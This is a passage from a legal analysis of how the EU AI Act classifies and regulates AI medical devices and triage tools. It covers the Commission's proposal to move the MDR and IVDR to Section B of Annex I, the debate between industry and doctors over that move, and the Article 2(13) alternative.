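The European Commission applied this exemption to a system that shows rescuers the location and body temperature of each casualty. The system organises these facts for the commander at the scene but does not rank the casualties. If it also sorted them by urgency, it would probably lose the exemption, because the Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. Requiring a doctor to confirm each ranking would not be enough to restore the exemption.

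The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health. The gait system evaluates each patient's health, so it appears to profile them. Most triage tools that rank individual patients probably do too. The exemption is therefore more useful for supporting tools than for systems that assess a patient's condition.

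A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons before it markets the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified registration in July 2026 but kept both duties.

### Which assessment procedure applies

When a device also falls within Annex III, the device-law procedure takes precedence under Article 43(3). The rule refers to systems that device law covers, which is wider than systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). It therefore also affects devices that are high-risk only because of Annex III:

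| System | High-risk under | Assessment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial triage device, class IIa or higher | Articles 6(1) and 6(2) | Device law, with a notified body |
| Commercial triage device, ordinary class I | Article 6(2) | Device law, by the manufacturer alone |
| Triage software that is not a medical device | Article 6(2) | AI Act, by the provider alone |
| In-house triage device | Article 6(2) | Unclear, but probably by the hospital alone |
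| In-house gait device | Article 6(2) | Unclear |

The class I row will rarely matter, because Rule 11 puts most triage devices in a higher class. The in-house rows are unclear because Article 43(3) of the AI Act refers the hospital to device law, but Article 5(5) of the MDR removes the usual assessment procedure. If the AI Act's own procedures apply instead, the hospital can assess a triage tool itself. For a biometric system such as the gait tool, it needs a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts).

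The starting date may also be unclear. Osborne Clarke reads the two routes as running "concurrently, not as alternatives". On that view, a commercial triage device could face the Annex III duties from 2 December 2027, eight months before the Article 6(1) duties begin. Article 43(3) settles the procedure but not the starting date, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

### Rules that apply whatever the class

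The MDCG and the AI Board have confirmed that the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 do not depend on a device's risk class. These rules therefore apply to class I and in-house devices too.

The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Two of the bans are close to medical uses. One forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and systems that rely on this exception are high-risk under Annex III. The other forbids biometric categorisation that infers certain characteristics, such as race or sexual orientation. Health is not one of these characteristics, so the gait system is high-risk but lawful under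 Article 5.

The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 12 that the ban on intimate images does not cover medical applications such as mammograms and anatomical simulations if the patient consents. In exceptional cases, medical professionals may also use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

Under Article 50, the provider of a class I chatbot must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A hospital that uses the gait system must tell patients that it is in operation. The Commission's published guidelines on these duties are not specific to health care, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* that the duties may apply to companies developing healthcare products with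 AI.

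## The proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I

The classifications described so far are based on the MDR and IVDR being in Section A of Annex I, but the European Commission has proposed moving both laws to Section B. The wording of Article 6(1) would not change, so a device that is high-risk today would still be high-risk. However, its manufacturer would no longer have most of the duties that follow from that classification.

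The move is part of a wider bill to simplify device law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025. One short article of the bill, reproduced in a position paper by the German Medical Association (2026), amends the AI Act by deleting points 11 and 12 from Section A and adding the MDR and IVDR to Section B.

### What would still apply to a high-risk device

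Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the only provisions that apply to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) because of a product in Section B:

- Article 6(1) itself;
- Article 60a, under which member states may allow companies to test such systems in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other EU laws and deal with existing systems and future reviews of the Act;
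- Articles 57 to 59 on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, but only to the extent that the sector's own law has taken over the AI Act's requirements.

The requirements on training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy are not on the list. A notified body would still assess the lung nodule program under the MDR, but it would check the AI-specific points only as far as the MDR required.

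Hospitals would also lose the duties that Article 26 of the AI Act places on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Deployers must control the data they feed into the system, monitor it, report incidents, and assign people to oversee it. The German Medical Association pointed out that the MDR has no concept of a deployer.

Reading the word "only" in Article 2(2) literally leads to some odd results. Article 2(2) does not list Article 50, so the provider of a class IIa medical chatbot would not have to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The provider of a class I chatbot still would, because that chatbot is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Most of the Act would not apply to a commercial class IIb triage device, but the full set of duties would probably still apply to a hospital's in-house triage tool that is high-risk only under Annex III. A court might avoid these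 results by reading Article 2(2) as limiting only the duties that follow from Article 6(1).

AI requirements would instead have to come through device law. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission add to the regulation's safety and performance requirements by delegated act, which the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Article 5(8) would require it to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when it made such rules for devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1) or use high-risk AI as a safety component. The high-risk classification would therefore still determine for which devices the Commission must consider those requirements.

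### How the machinery rules differ

The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. In recital 42 of the 2026 amending regulation, they explained that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap, but that protection against AI risks had to stay consistent with the AI Act. They attached stricter conditions to the move than the Commission has proposed for medical devices:

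| | Machinery | Medical devices (Commission proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission write AI rules for the sector? | Yes | No, but it may |
| How closely must they follow the AI Act? | They must reflect its requirements and give consistent protection | The Commission must take its requirements into account |
| Which parts of the Act count? | The requirements for high-risk systems, plus duties on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents | The requirements for high-risk systems |
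| Deadline | The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | None in Article 5(7) or 5(8) |

The legislator set the machinery deadline to match the date when the high-risk duties start for products, to avoid a legal gap. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

The AI Act already uses the device proposal's weaker wording for civil aviation, where the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes sector rules. The proposal therefore treats devices more like aircraft than machinery. Neither the machinery rules nor the device proposal replaces the deployer duties in Article 26.

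### From the December 2025 proposal to the committee vote

The Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I in its device-law bill of December 2025. In the separate Digital Omnibus, which became the 2026 amending regulation, it left them in Section A and proposed only to delay the high-risk rules.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted by a large majority to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B through the Digital Omnibus, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly alongside device law. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May that largely followed the Council's position. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the medical technology trade association MedTech Europe, the deal exempted industrial AI after sustained pressure from Germany, but not medical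 devices.

The debate then returned to the device-law bill, which the law firm Taylor Wessing expected to become the main forum for the issue (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). Parliament's public health committee (SANT) leads the work on the bill. Its rapporteur, the German MEP Oliver Schenk, said in July that he wanted negotiations with the Council and Commission to begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung*, 2026).

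The committee voted on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's proposal, with certain changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, criticised the reform for its exemptions from the AI Act. The committee therefore probably kept the move to Section B, but it may have changed the conditions. The difference between "take into account" and an order like the one for machinery would matter greatly to manufacturers.

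The full Parliament does not appear to have voted on the proposal as of 5 December 2026. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), from the Spanish medical news outlet Redacción Médica, announced a December vote, though this may have been the committee vote. In June, the Council understood that Parliament planned to vote in early 2027.

The Council does not appear to have adopted a position either. Its most detailed public account is a progress report of 5 June 2026, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to the report, several delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, and some wanted to supplement the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. But delegations also questioned several of the new powers to amend requirements by delegated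 act. Those doubts make the move harder to agree, because the proposal relies mainly on such powers to replace the AI Act's requirements. Health ministers took note of the report in June and left the next stage to Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July and had promised quick progress, according to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*.

### The industry's case for a single set of rules

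MedTech Europe campaigned for the move with COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry. They argued that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In their view, the AI Act's duties add complexity and paperwork without raising the standard, and could delay patients' access to new technology. In June 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) again asked Parliament and the Council to support the Commission's amendment. MedTech Europe did not estimate the cost of the extra duties in its statement on the May deal.

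MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples. A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In an AI-enabled glucose monitor, the dangers of the AI and the device are inseparable, so the association wants one legal framework to cover both.

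The glucose monitor is the better example because device law already requires the manufacturer to address the risk that a false reading from the algorithm will lead a patient to take the wrong dose of insulin. The pathology example is weaker because MedTech Europe objected to "a separate conformity pathway for the AI component", but the AI Act provides for a single combined assessment.

The manufacturer must still satisfy two laws within that assessment, follow guidance on both and find a notified body authorised to apply both. Moving medical devices to Section B would remove much of this work. Gilbert, a commentator interviewed by Medical Device Network, welcomed the idea of adding the AI requirements to device law but said it was unclear when or if this would happen. However, companies would then have access to the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes only to the extent that device law had incorporated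 the Act's requirements.

In recital 37, the European Parliament and Council rejected the claim of duplication. They said the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because the Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. They also pointed to provisions that let a company fit AI checks into its existing risk and quality management systems, and told the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to use them.

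Recital 37 describes how the two laws should fit together but does not compare their requirements one by one, so it does not settle the dispute. Elsewhere in the same regulation, the legislator accepted that overlaps could occur. Recital 42 gives possible overlap as a reason for moving machinery to Section B, and recital 5 refers to minimising duplication. The duplication claim is most plausible for general duties such as risk management and least plausible for automatic logging.

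### Objections from doctors, academics and testing companies

Two days before Parliament's vote in March, the academics Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu argued for keeping devices in Section A in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). They argued that devices moved to Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Device law looks mainly at safety and performance, so in their view it does not fully address biased training data or unequal results across patient groups. They also expected the move to spread AI rules across several sector laws, each with new delegated acts and guidance, and so to create more legal uncertainty.

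The academics' argument about hospitals is harder for the industry to answer. Many AI risks arise when clinicians use a device, for example by relying on it for patients it was not designed for. The MDR and IVDR focus on manufacturers, so better product requirements would not replace the deployer duties. The academics' argument about timing has weakened since March. They wanted to keep safeguards that would apply from the outset, but the legislator has since postponed the high-risk duties for devices to August 2028.

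The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) also wanted to keep the current system. In a March 2026 position paper, it argued that the AI Act already contains simplifications for devices and that further guidance would help companies more than another change to the law (CPME, 2026).

The German Medical Association was more open to compromise. It supported the aims of the device-law bill and proposed dropping the move or, failing that, writing the AI Act's requirements and deployer duties into the MDR. It argued that doctors must be able to oversee and overrule an AI system's recommendations because they are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment. If neither option succeeded, it wanted Article 5(8) to oblige the Commission to "include" the AI Act's requirements. It also wanted the move to take effect only once the replacement rules applied, because devices could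 otherwise be subject to neither set of AI requirements for a time.

The association considered human oversight too important to leave to delegated acts alone. The machinery reform weakens that objection somewhat, since the legislator used delegated acts there too. But the legislator also told the Commission which provisions to reflect in those acts and by when, whereas the device proposal specifies neither the provisions nor a deadline.

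The TÜV-Verband warned on 3 December that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell testing and certification, so they have a commercial interest in keeping outside assessment, which is clearest in the association's objection to fewer checks. If devices moved to Section B, notified bodies would still take part in every assessment under device law that now requires them, but they would have less to examine.

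### Article 2(13) as a middle course

While devices remain in Section A, Article 2(13) lets the Commission reduce overlap without removing all the duties. The Commission may limit a duty for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) if product law already gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the duties, and the conditions and extent of each limit.

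The power covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the requirements for the system itself, and Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management and the duties of importers and distributors. The lung nodule program shows how this might work:

- **Risk management:** The MDR already requires it throughout the device's life, so the Commission could limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act's duty.
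- **Training data:** The MDR requires clinical evidence about the finished program. That is not the same as checking the scans used to train it for bias, so the case for a limit is weaker.
- **Automatic logging:** The MDR has no specific rule that could replace the AI Act's requirement, so the Commission would have little basis for a limit.
- **The hospital's duties:** Article 26 is outside the power, so the hospital would still have to arrange human oversight and monitor the program.

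This approach suits the evidence better than moving every duty at once, because it requires comparing the two laws for each duty. But it leaves manufacturers less certain. The Commission must act by the deadline, but the article does not specify how much relief it must give, and a manufacturer preparing for August 2028 may not know the result until a year before.

The comparison in Article 2(13) covers only the AI Act and the laws in Section A, so the limits for medical devices will no longer serve a purpose if Parliament and the Council later move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. If the move takes effect after 2 August 2028, manufacturers could first have to comply with the AI Act directly and then switch to new requirements under device law.

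### How a lower device class could end high-risk status

The device-law bill could also affect Article 6(1) by changing the risk classes of some devices. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the bill would relax the classification rules for certain devices and remove the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. According to the Council of the EU, it would also match the notified body's involvement more closely to a device's risk and allow more flexibility in how and how often the body carries out checks.

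Most of these changes would not affect a device's classification under the AI Act. A device that moves from class IIb to class IIa still needs a notified body, and so does one that receives fewer audits. High-risk status under Article 6(1) ends only if the device no longer needs third-party assessment. For software, that depends on whether the final text lets more products under Rule 11 fall into class I.

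An app that uses AI to recommend exercises to patients with back pain provides information for treatment decisions, so it is currently in class IIa, needs a notified body and is high-risk. If the final reform put such apps in ordinary class I, the app would still be a medical device and meet condition (a), but the manufacturer could certify it alone, so it would no longer meet condition (b). It would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) even though the algorithm, its users and the text of the AI Act had not changed. But if the app also had a measuring function, it would probably remain high-risk.

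For this app, being in class I would have a greater effect than the move to Section B. With only the move, the app would still be high-risk, and the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it wrote rules for such devices. If the app were in class I, proposed Article 5(8) would not cover it, so the Commission would not have to do this.
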